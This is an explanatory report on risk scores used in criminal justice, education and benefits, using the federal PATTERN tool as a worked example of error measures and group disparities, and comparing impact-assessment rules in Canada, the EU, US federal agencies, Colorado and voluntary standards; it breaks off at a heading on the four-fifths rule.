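# Risk assessment frameworks for AI systems in high-stakes decisions, and their equity problems

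## How a risk score is built and what it decides

Courts, prisons, schools and benefit agencies often have to make decisions based on what a person may do later. Many of them use a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest, dropping out of school or an unlawful claim. Some scoring tools are machine-learning models with many inputs, and some are points tables that a clerk could add up on paper. The scores affect how long people stay in prison, what schooling they get and whether they receive their benefits.

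This is usually called risk assessment. Lawmakers and standards bodies use the same phrase for an examination of the tool itself, which covers how accurate it is, whom it may harm, and what its owner should do about that. An assessment framework is a law, standard or questionnaire for judging a tool in this way. Many frameworks call for an impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may affect, how, and what the people in charge will do about it.

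The US federal prison system has both a risk-scoring tool and a small framework for assessing that tool. The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), rates how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. The framework is part of the First Step Act of 2018, the law that led to PATTERN. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the watchdog office of Congress, explains that the attorney general must validate the tool every year and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups among prisoners with the same classification.

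Scoring tools of this kind turn up in three sectors:

- In criminal justice they predict a new arrest or a missed court date, and judges, prison staff and parole boards act on the result.
- In education they predict dropping out or failing, and teachers, counsellors and administrators act on it.
- In benefits they predict an unlawful or mistaken claim, and caseworkers and fraud investigators act on it.

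### From a prisoner's file to a category

PATTERN is easy to examine because the government publishes its whole points table. Its designers first chose an outcome to predict. On the general scale, this is any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. A separate scale predicts arrests for violence, and each scale has versions for men and women. The designers then chose the items. Before the tool came into use in January 2020, officials removed two items that they believed would widen racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Justice Department. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how consultants derived the points for each item in the current version, 1.3, from statistical models estimated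 on prison records.

The table shows the points a hypothetical man of 25 would get on the general scale for men, using the scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). He has a high school degree, no need for drug treatment and a middling criminal record (4 to 6 points on the scale that federal courts use for sentencing). He has no history of violence or escape and no misconduct in prison, and he has not yet completed any programmes. The last column shows his points at 45 with the same file.

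| Item | Possible points | At 25 | At 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 to 35 | 35 | 14 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Education | −2 to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Drug treatment | −6 to 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Ten other items, including past violence, misconduct and completed programmes | −14 to 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −22 to 109 | 43 | 22 |

Cut points turn the total into a category. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* sets minimum risk on this scale at 5 points or less, low at 6 to 39, medium at 40 to 54, and high at 55 or more. The man is therefore medium risk at age 25 and low risk at age 45. On the violence scale, his 21 points at age 25 are low risk, but he remains medium overall because the final level is the higher of the two on the scoring form made available by NACDL, the association of criminal defence lawyers.

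Small changes would lower his score. On his 26th birthday he loses seven points for age and drops to 36, which is low risk, without having done anything. If he completes one programme before then, he loses three points and drops to 40, which is still medium risk. A second would take him to 37.

Other men have much less room to lower their scores. Age and criminal history together account for up to 75 of the 109 possible points, while all the deductions together total 22. A man under 30 in the top band for criminal history therefore cannot reach low risk. Even with a clean prison record, a degree, no drug problem and the maximum number of courses, he has at least 46 points. Finishing residential drug treatment takes off fewer points (four) than never having needed it (six). The National Institute of Justice found that men who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 had lost 7.5 points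 on average between their first and last assessments, and that about a third of that drop came from getting older.

The cut points are a policy choice added to the statistics. The First Step Act required four categories, consultants set the boundaries, and in April 2022 the attorney general moved those on the general scales, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Boundaries also exaggerate small differences. A man with 39 points and a man with 40 have almost the same file, but one is classed as low risk and the other as medium. Among the men released that year, 31% of the low category were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years, compared with 59% of the medium category. About four in ten men in the medium category had neither outcome, and the score cannot distinguish them from the rest.

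### What turns on the category

The First Step Act lets eligible prisoners earn time credits, days that count towards leaving prison early. As eCFR's *First Step Act Time Credits* (2022), the online text of the federal regulation, has it, a prisoner earns ten days for every thirty days of successful participation in recommended programmes or activities. Someone whom the Bureau of Prisons has rated minimum or low risk at the last two assessments earns fifteen. (In practice, GAO notes, the Bureau awards the days by status, and a prisoner can earn them when no programme is available.)

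Everyone starts at the lower rate of 10 days of credit per period. In a worked example in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Federal Time Credit Application*, a low-risk prisoner who has a second assessment after 180 days earns 10 days per period for the first six periods and 15 from the seventh. He earns 150 days over the first twelve periods and 180 over each later twelve, while a medium-risk prisoner earns 120 over every twelve.

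The risk category matters more when prisoners try to use their credits. A low-risk prisoner can put the first 365 days towards early supervised release and the rest towards a halfway house or home confinement. A medium-risk or high-risk prisoner has to petition the warden. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's summary, the warden must find that the person would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk, and is unlikely to reoffend. Approving the petition is an override, an official's decision that departs from what the score recommends. Overrides are rare here. GAO counted 304 petitions between February 2023 and February 2025, of which the Bureau approved 36, all from medium-risk prisoners. At the end of 2024, about 25,000 people in the two higher categories were eligible to earn credits, so the great majority had not petitioned. The man with 43 points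 will probably not be able to use the days he is earning until his score falls.

### Measuring the mistakes

Any tool that sorts people this way misclassifies some of them, and most fairness disputes are about how to count the mistakes. Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 people as high risk, nobody acts on the flags, and it later becomes clear who had the predicted outcome.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
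|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, which here is 200 of 700, or 29%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed, which here is 100 of 300, or 33%.

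Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Of the 400 people flagged, 200 did, so it is 50%. The 200 mistaken flags are 29% of the people who did not have the outcome but 50% of the people flagged, so the tool's defenders and critics can both quote a correct figure.

A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Suppose a tool flags 200 people from the north of a city and 200 from the south. If 100 of the flagged people in each half have the outcome, a flag indicates the same risk in both places. If 120 northerners and 80 southerners do, the flag overstates the risk of southerners relative to northerners, a failure called differential prediction. The check has to cover unflagged people too, because a tool can be calibrated among flagged people but not among the rest.

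AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. The invented group has 300 times 700, or 210,000, such pairs. The tool ranks 100,000 of them correctly and 20,000 incorrectly, and in the other 90,000 both people have the same flag. Correct pairs plus half the ties make 145,000, and dividing by 210,000 gives an AUC of 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the cut point, so it is useful for comparing tools but does little to show how many people a particular cut point will misclassify.

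PATTERN's figures for men are close to those of the invented tool. Counting medium and high as flagged, the National Institute of Justice reports a false positive rate of 29%, a false negative rate of 30% and an AUC of 0.775 for general recidivism over three years. Positive predictive value is 68%, well above the invented tool's 50%, mostly because the base rate among these men was higher, at 47%. The tool flagged 5,393 men who had no new arrest or return to custody within three years. These men were not harmed by their scores, because they had all left prison before the tool came into use and researchers scored them in retrospect, but the same scores do disadvantage prisoners today.

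### Who bears the error

Which kind of error causes harm depends on what the agency does with a flag. In punitive use, the agency uses a score to impose a burden. A court might detain everyone the invented tool flags, or a benefit office might stop payments to flagged claimants while it investigates. The errors then harm the 200 false positives, who go to jail or lose their income over something they were never going to do.

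Now suppose a school uses the same tool, with the same errors, to offer free tutoring. Using a score to offer help is called assistive use. The false positives are offered tutoring they don't need, which does them little harm, apart perhaps from some embarrassment. The errors mainly hurt the 100 false negatives, who get no tutoring and drop out.

The opposite error also has consequences in each case. A false negative in court can mean releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, and a false positive in a school can mean spending money on tutoring for pupils who would have done fine without it. But most of the harm from these errors falls on people other than the person scored. So when a tool has a higher false positive rate for one group, that group has a much stronger complaint if the tool is used to punish than if it is used to help. When the group has a higher false negative rate,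 its complaint is much stronger if the tool is used to help. A fairness measure that ignores how the score is used can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which group is worse off.

Risk scores are often used both to help people and to impose burdens on them, and PATTERN is used in both ways. Under the policy of the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026), staff recommend programmes on the basis of the risk and needs assessments, and GAO describes the model that guides such programmes in prisons as putting higher-risk people first. A medium rating is therefore a reason to offer a prisoner a place on a course. The same rating also limits his credits and makes leaving early depend on the warden. Withholding credits counts as a burden when judging errors, even if credits are seen as a reward, because the prisoner serves more days in prison than a man with a slightly lower score would.

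### What equity covers

Equity problems with risk scores come in several forms, and fixing one can leave the others where they were.

A tool may be wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. For example, PATTERN's general scales overpredict recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners.

The general scale placed 59% of Black men and 38% of white men in the medium and high categories, according to counts published by the National Institute of Justice. Much of this gap comes from the two most heavily weighted items, criminal history and age. A third of white men were in the lowest band for criminal history, compared with 12% of Black men, and the white men were older. Regulators in some fields measure such gaps with the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable results divided by that of the most favoured group.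 The Institute says such a gap need not be bias, since groups may differ in actual risk, but that it is often difficult or impossible to tell a real difference from a product of biased data. Arrest data are the main concern because of label bias, which arises when the recorded outcome (an arrest) differs from the outcome of interest (a crime) by different amounts across groups.

The same risk category can have serious consequences for one person and none for another. Among people released in the year to September 2019, about 57% of the men and 88% of the women had offences that would have let them earn the extra credits, so a mistaken medium rating would have harmed a larger share of the women. A prisoner under a final deportation order cannot use credits, so even a correct low rating does not bring them an earlier transfer.

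Some people can contest a risk score more easily than others. A federal prisoner can look up the points table and recalculate the score, but may find it harder to get an official to explain it. Staff now press a button, and the software calculates the score from the prisoner's data in the case management system. At one of the four prisons that GAO visited, a staff member did not know which factors went into the score. Outside prisons, a pupil or benefit claimant may never learn that a score exists, though those with a lawyer or a persistent parent are more likely to find out.

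## Rules that require an impact assessment

People cannot check a score they do not know about, so several governments require the organisations that build or use scoring tools to examine them, usually through an impact assessment. Officials or suppliers answer a set of questions about the tool before it goes into use. The questions are similar across frameworks. The frameworks differ more in what further duties, if any, follow from the answers, and in whether outsiders ever read them. None of the frameworks limits how much more often a tool may be wrong about one group than about another.

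### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has a compulsory questionnaire that works rather like a risk score for projects. It is required by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019 and has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that an institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to one, which is broad enough to include a points table on paper. A system is still covered if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But the directive binds only federal institutions, and the provinces run most of Canada's courts, schools and welfare programmes.

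The department that wants to use a system fills in the questionnaire itself, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still fit the system it built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (as it stood in May 2026) has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 of those points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risk, such as consulting people, checking data quality and providing a way to appeal.

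Suppose a department plans a score that picks out suspicious benefit claims, and its answers add up to 95 of the 169 risk points. That is 56%, which puts the project at Level III, high impact. If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which takes 62 points, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. The deduction lowers the score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves the project to Level II, moderate impact. With 61 mitigation points, the project stays at Level III.

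That one point matters because the level determines the department's duties. The table gives the main ones, from the directive's text of April 2023.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | Documentation | None |
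| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with checks on completion | Treasury Board |

The department chooses its own reviewers, who can be academics, government specialists or contracted vendors. It must publish the review or a summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. At the higher impact levels, a client who is refused a benefit must get a plain-language explanation that includes the main factors behind the decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The type of expert review and the extent of human involvement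 still depend on the impact level.

On equity, the questionnaire requires departments to state whether the project serves groups that face discrimination, how it affects people with disabilities, how the algorithm uses protected characteristics, and how well the system performs for clients with different identities. The directive also requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias before launch and, for systems above the lowest impact levels, to analyze effects by gender and other identity factors. The 2023 text does not specify a measure for the bias test, such as the false positive rate, or a limit that a tool has to meet.

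The scoring instructions require a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On the mitigation questions, this means the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On the risk questions, the rule works against the purpose of the assessment, because a department that never found out how its tool affects disabled people can end up with a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem.

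Canada's framework does better than the others on publication. Departments must post the final results in English and French on the government's open data portal. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance machine-learning tool, for example, is 20 pages long and includes the individual questions and answers. The tool was rated at the lowest level, so it needed no special training or approval. Publication lets outsiders see and dispute how a department rated its own project, though the Treasury Board Secretariat both oversees compliance and maintains the questionnaire.

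### The EU's high-risk list and its ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), better known as the AI Act, uses a list where Canada uses a score. If a system's purpose is on the high-risk list in Annex III, duties fall on its provider, the company or agency that develops it, and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Much of the list concerns decisions that courts, schools and benefit agencies make with risk scores:

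- In law enforcement, it includes systems that assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending, as well as systems that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation. The Act counts the execution of criminal penalties as law enforcement, so prison and probation scores are on the list as well.
- In education, it includes systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should get, or watch for cheating in tests.
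- In public benefits, it includes systems with which authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Some common scores fit this list poorly. A dropout warning predicts whether a student will leave school, which is neither an admission decision nor obviously a learning outcome, so a school that uses one to offer tutoring may have no duties. A fraud score used only to choose which claimants to investigate does not itself decide eligibility, but an agency that cuts off payments based on the score would have trouble arguing that the list does not apply.

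The Act's definition of an AI system is also narrower than the Canadian one. The software has to infer from its inputs how to produce predictions or decisions, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. PATTERN applies a fixed table of points that statisticians derived from data, and it is not obvious whether the Act would count such a tool as an AI system. Providers can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a score that predicts a person's behaviour is clearly profiling.

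Since February 2025 the Act has banned using an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. A police force could not flag a man as a future burglar based only on his address and debts. A probation service could probably still use a system that scores a convicted burglar's risk of reoffending from his criminal record and have an officer weigh the result, though the system would be classed as high-risk.

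Most of the argument will be about the word "solely". Almost any tool has some input besides profiling, or an official who looks at the output, so an agency can often redesign its process to stay legal. The ban does stop the crudest systems, but people depend on the duties for high-risk systems to protect them from the rest, and those duties have not started yet.

### What builders and users have to do under the Act

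The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, examine the system's data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and correct any it finds. Its instructions to deployers must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups.

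The provider also chooses the thresholds and, in the three sectors above, checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. A provider whose tool has a false positive rate of 20% for one ethnic group and 35% for another could pass its own test if it had decided in advance that a gap of that size was acceptable. National regulators could object afterwards, and discrimination law still applies, but the Act sets no numerical limit on such gaps.

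Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment by the deployer. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for nearly everything on the high-risk list. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6*, a law firm's guide, notes that the exception is critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, and that banks and insurers have to do an assessment when they score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A school or benefit office that wants to use a high-risk system must write down, before first use:

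- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must update the document when any of this changes, and it can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it does not need the authority's approval to go ahead. Article 27 does not require any statistics. A benefit office could write that a fraud score may harm people with a migration background, describe its complaints desk, and comply without calculating how often the score wrongly flags these people.

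How much the public can see depends on the sector. Public authorities have to enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the rights assessment. Police and migration authorities use a closed section of the database and do not have to supply the summary. A parent could therefore look up what a school concluded about its admissions software, but someone scored by the police could not look up the assessment of the scoring system. The closed section is meant to keep suspects from learning about investigative methods. That makes sense for surveillance tools but much less sense for a reoffending score, because people have to know about the score to dispute it.

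The penalties are also weaker for Article 27. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, which include the general duties of deployers but not the rights assessment. Member states must set penalties for the remaining duties and can decide how far to fine their own public authorities.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. This amending law postponed the duties for everything on the Annex III list, including risk management and Article 27, to 2 December 2027. The ban on crime prediction stayed in force.

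The duties generally do not apply to a system that was already on the market before the start date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. That deadline did not move, but it now covers more systems because the start date is later. A benefit office originally had to have its fraud score in place before August 2026 to get the longer period. Now it can buy one in November 2027 and still have until August 2030.

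EU lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Without it, companies would have had to prove compliance before anyone had settled what compliance meant, which would have raised their costs. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) reports that EU leaders presented the changes as technical simplifications, but many civil society organisations disagreed. Both views can be right, because the standards were late and people whom agencies score during the delay go without the protections.

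The Omnibus also rewrote parts of Article 27. Deployers that process personal data often already have to do a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, and they may now refer to its sections or copy parts of it into the rights assessment. This saves duplicate work, but offices may paste in text about data security, which privacy officers know best, where they should be considering discrimination. The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire template, and the European Commission says it is still preparing guidelines that include one.

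A change to the rules on sensitive data could matter more for equity. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other systems. They may use the data only if other data would not work, and they must protect it and delete it afterwards. The permission creates no duty to check for bias. The article also forbids passing the data to other parties, so an outside researcher who wants to repeat an agency's calculation needs another legal basis.

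National equality bodies and similar watchdogs still have the right to see documents that the Act requires, but they now request them from the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company or agency if necessary. Lawmakers added that watchdogs keep any powers they have under other laws. The change might speed up their access if the authority is well staffed, but would slow it if the authority is overloaded.

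### US federal agencies after M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, sets rules on AI for US federal agencies through memos. Memo M-25-21, from April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact under the memo include law enforcement risk assessments about individuals and decisions about access to federal benefits.

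Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, its costs, and the results of an independent review within the agency. An official must then accept the risk. Agencies must also monitor the system, train the people who use it, ensure that a human can intervene, and give affected people a way to appeal. Under the memo, agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that do not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, for example when they would impede critical operations.

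Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of waivers, but they do not have to publish their impact assessments.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 Biden administration memo with stronger rules on equity. For AI that affected people's rights, M-24-10 required agencies to assess in real-world conditions whether a system performed significantly differently across demographic groups. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the system if they could not. They also had to notify people harmed by AI-supported decisions and offer a way to opt out where practicable. M-25-21 dropped the notice and opt-out rules and the test for disparities, so an agency can now comply without calculating error rates by race.

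The Trump administration argued that the earlier rules were bureaucratic and slowed the adoption of useful technology. This has some merit, since M-24-10 applied many procedural requirements to a wide range of systems. But the test for disparities was one of the few requirements in these frameworks that forced agencies to produce evidence about groups, and it is hard to see how an agency could check for civil rights problems without a similar test. Civil rights law still applies to agencies that skip the test. PATTERN has a stronger safeguard than most federal tools because the First Step Act, which a memo cannot repeal, separately requires a yearly review for unwarranted disparities.

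### Colorado's law and its replacement

Neither memo applies to states. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from AI. It covered decisions on jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe the steps taken to reduce it and the metrics used to evaluate the system. The attorney general could demand these documents, but the public could not.

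Colorado's law never took effect in practice. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it started. He objected that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law generally focuses on intentional conduct, and he worried about the burden on a growing industry. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the old law while its replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

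On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It does not require impact assessments or impose a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The old law remains law until the new one takes effect.

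The new law focuses on individual decisions. Where automated technology materially influences an important decision, the deployer must tell the person beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong personal data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, be trained for the job, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system. Deployers must keep records for three years.

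These rights are limited. People can correct the data that went into a score, but the law does not let them demand a change to the score itself. Companies must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must generally give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

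The bill leaves out much of what agencies use risk scores for, including criminal justice. It covers public benefits and education, but it exempts activities related to fraud prevention technology, which could include scores that select claimants for investigation. It also exempts routine student support that does not materially influence an important decision, which probably includes most dropout warnings. The bill defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, and it's unclear to what extent that includes a county benefits office.

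Businesses had objected most to the old law's broad risk management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology*. A small employer that buys hiring software knows little about how it works, but the old law could have required it to assess the software every year. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, the federal government singled out Colorado's, saying that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might lead models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

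The argument for the old approach is that discrimination by a scoring tool is a pattern across many decisions. A woman who is denied a benefit can learn from the new notice that an algorithm played a part, and she may get a wrong income figure corrected. But the notice covers only her own case, so she can't learn from it whether the tool rejects women twice as often as equally eligible men. The deployer could calculate that, but the new law gives it no particular reason to.

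Existing anti-discrimination law still gives a company some reason to assess its system. The bill replacing Colorado's 2024 law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under anti-discrimination law for decisions their technology influenced, and it voids contracts in which one shifts liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Neither using an algorithm nor complying with the new rules is a defence. A victim still needs evidence of discrimination to win, and the impact assessments would have been an obvious place for state investigators to look for it. But a notice and a human reviewer may help more people who are refused something than an annual document that few would have read. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

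### Voluntary methods

Several other methods have no legal force of their own, though laws sometimes refer to them. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, gave companies a defence if they followed the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and corrected their own violations. The law that replaced it has no such defence.

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first sets up responsibilities, then works out the context and who may be affected, then measures the risks, and then decides which to act on. The measure function includes evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The framework lets the organisation choose the measure and decide how much risk to tolerate. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called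 on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives organisations guidance on when to do an impact assessment, whom to involve, how to record the effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to connect the results to the rest of their risk management. Because it is guidance, companies cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, which requires them to have an impact assessment process. A certificate shows that this process exists, but a certified company can still use a tool that makes far more errors for some groups than for others.

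In 2021, Janneke Gerards and colleagues at Utrecht University developed the IAMA, an impact assessment for human rights and algorithms, for the Dutch interior ministry. The work came soon after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The IAMA guides a discussion among officials, lawyers, data scientists and others, and does not produce a score. The team first considers why the agency wants an algorithm, then the data and the model, and then how staff will use the output. Finally, it goes through the fundamental rights at stake and considers how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive option would work, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In 2022 the lower house of parliament called on the government to make such assessments compulsory for algorithms that make evaluations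 or decisions about people, but a parliamentary motion does not bind agencies by itself.

HUDERIA is a similar method from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 to support a new treaty on AI and human rights. Countries that join the treaty have to assess the risks of AI systems, but they can use another method. A HUDERIA assessment starts by analysing the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. The team then consults people whom the system may affect and rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood. Finally, it writes a plan to reduce the harm. HUDERIA gives consultation a larger role than most other frameworks, which helps identify harms that officials would not think of, such as a claimant being too ashamed to appeal.

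### The frameworks side by side

The table covers the rules as they stand in December 2026, including Colorado's outgoing law for comparison. "Figures by group" means results, such as error rates, for separate demographic groups.

| Framework | What is assessed | By whom | Figures by group required? | Pass mark | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | New federal systems that make or support decisions about clients | The department | No; bias testing with no set measure | None; the score sets the level | Full results online | More duties at higher levels; Level IV needs Treasury Board approval |
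| EU AI Act, provider duties (from 2 December 2027) | High-risk systems | The provider | Only "when appropriate", in the instructions for deployers | The provider sets its own thresholds | Entry in an EU database, closed for law enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from 2 December 2027) | A deployer's use of a high-risk system | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers | No | None | Summary from public authorities, except in law enforcement and migration | Notice to the regulator; member states set penalties |
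| US memo M-25-21 | High-impact AI in federal agencies | The agency | No; M-24-10 required a test for disparities | None | Inventory of uses and summary of waivers | Agency must stop non-compliant uses unless it grants a waiver |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (on the books until 1 January 2027, but not enforced) | High-risk systems in important decisions | The deployer, every year | No; an analysis of discrimination risk | None; a duty of reasonable care | General statement on the website; assessments only to the attorney general | Action by the attorney general |
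| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | No assessment of the tool; review of single decisions on request | The deployer | No | None | Notice to the person concerned | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Any AI system | Any organisation that chooses to | No; fairness evaluation with no set measure | None | No duty | None |
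| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any AI system | Any organisation that chooses to | No | None | No duty | None |
| Dutch IAMA | Government algorithms | A mixed team in the agency | No | None; a judgement of proportionality | No duty | None |
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | AI systems that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Public or private organisations, with affected people | No | None; harms rated by severity and likelihood | No duty | None |

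## Rules that require measured results for each group

A few American rules require an agency or company to calculate a tool's results for each demographic group. The First Step Act requires this for PATTERN, and New York City requires it for software that screens job applicants. Federal hiring guidance also sets a ratio below which officials suspect discrimination. But the rules use different measures, and PATTERN does well on some and badly on others.

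### The yearly review of PATTERN

The First Step Act requires a yearly review of its risk assessment tool, and the National Institute of Justice hires outside consultants to do it. The 2023 review covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It tests the tool's predictive accuracy, whether prisoners can change their scores, and whether the tool is racially and ethnically neutral. The two consultants and a colleague applied the same three tests in a criminology journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025).

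The reviewers call a tool a strong predictor if its AUC, a measure of accuracy, is at least 0.714. PATTERN's general scale for men meets that threshold.

The Act rewards prisoners for lowering their risk, so it matters whether scores can change. Of the 29,954 men with at least two assessments, 30.5% moved to a lower category on the general scale between their first and last assessments, and 3% moved to a higher one. Within three years of release, 35.5% of the men who moved down had a new arrest or returned to federal custody, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed in the same category and 64.8% of those who moved up. This doesn't prove that prison courses made anyone safer, because men who take courses and keep out of trouble may have been lower risk all along.

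The neutrality test is the least settled of the three. The reviewers note that neutrality can be measured in many ways, and they report several measures. The Act requires the department to reduce any disparities it finds as far as possible, but it sets no level at which the Bureau of Prisons would have to stop using the tool. PATTERN has stayed in use although every review since the current version came out has found that it predicts differently across racial groups.

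The review also includes the counts behind its figures, broken down by race, risk category and outcome, so outsiders can calculate measures that the reviewers did not choose. None of the impact assessments in the previous section guarantees this.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

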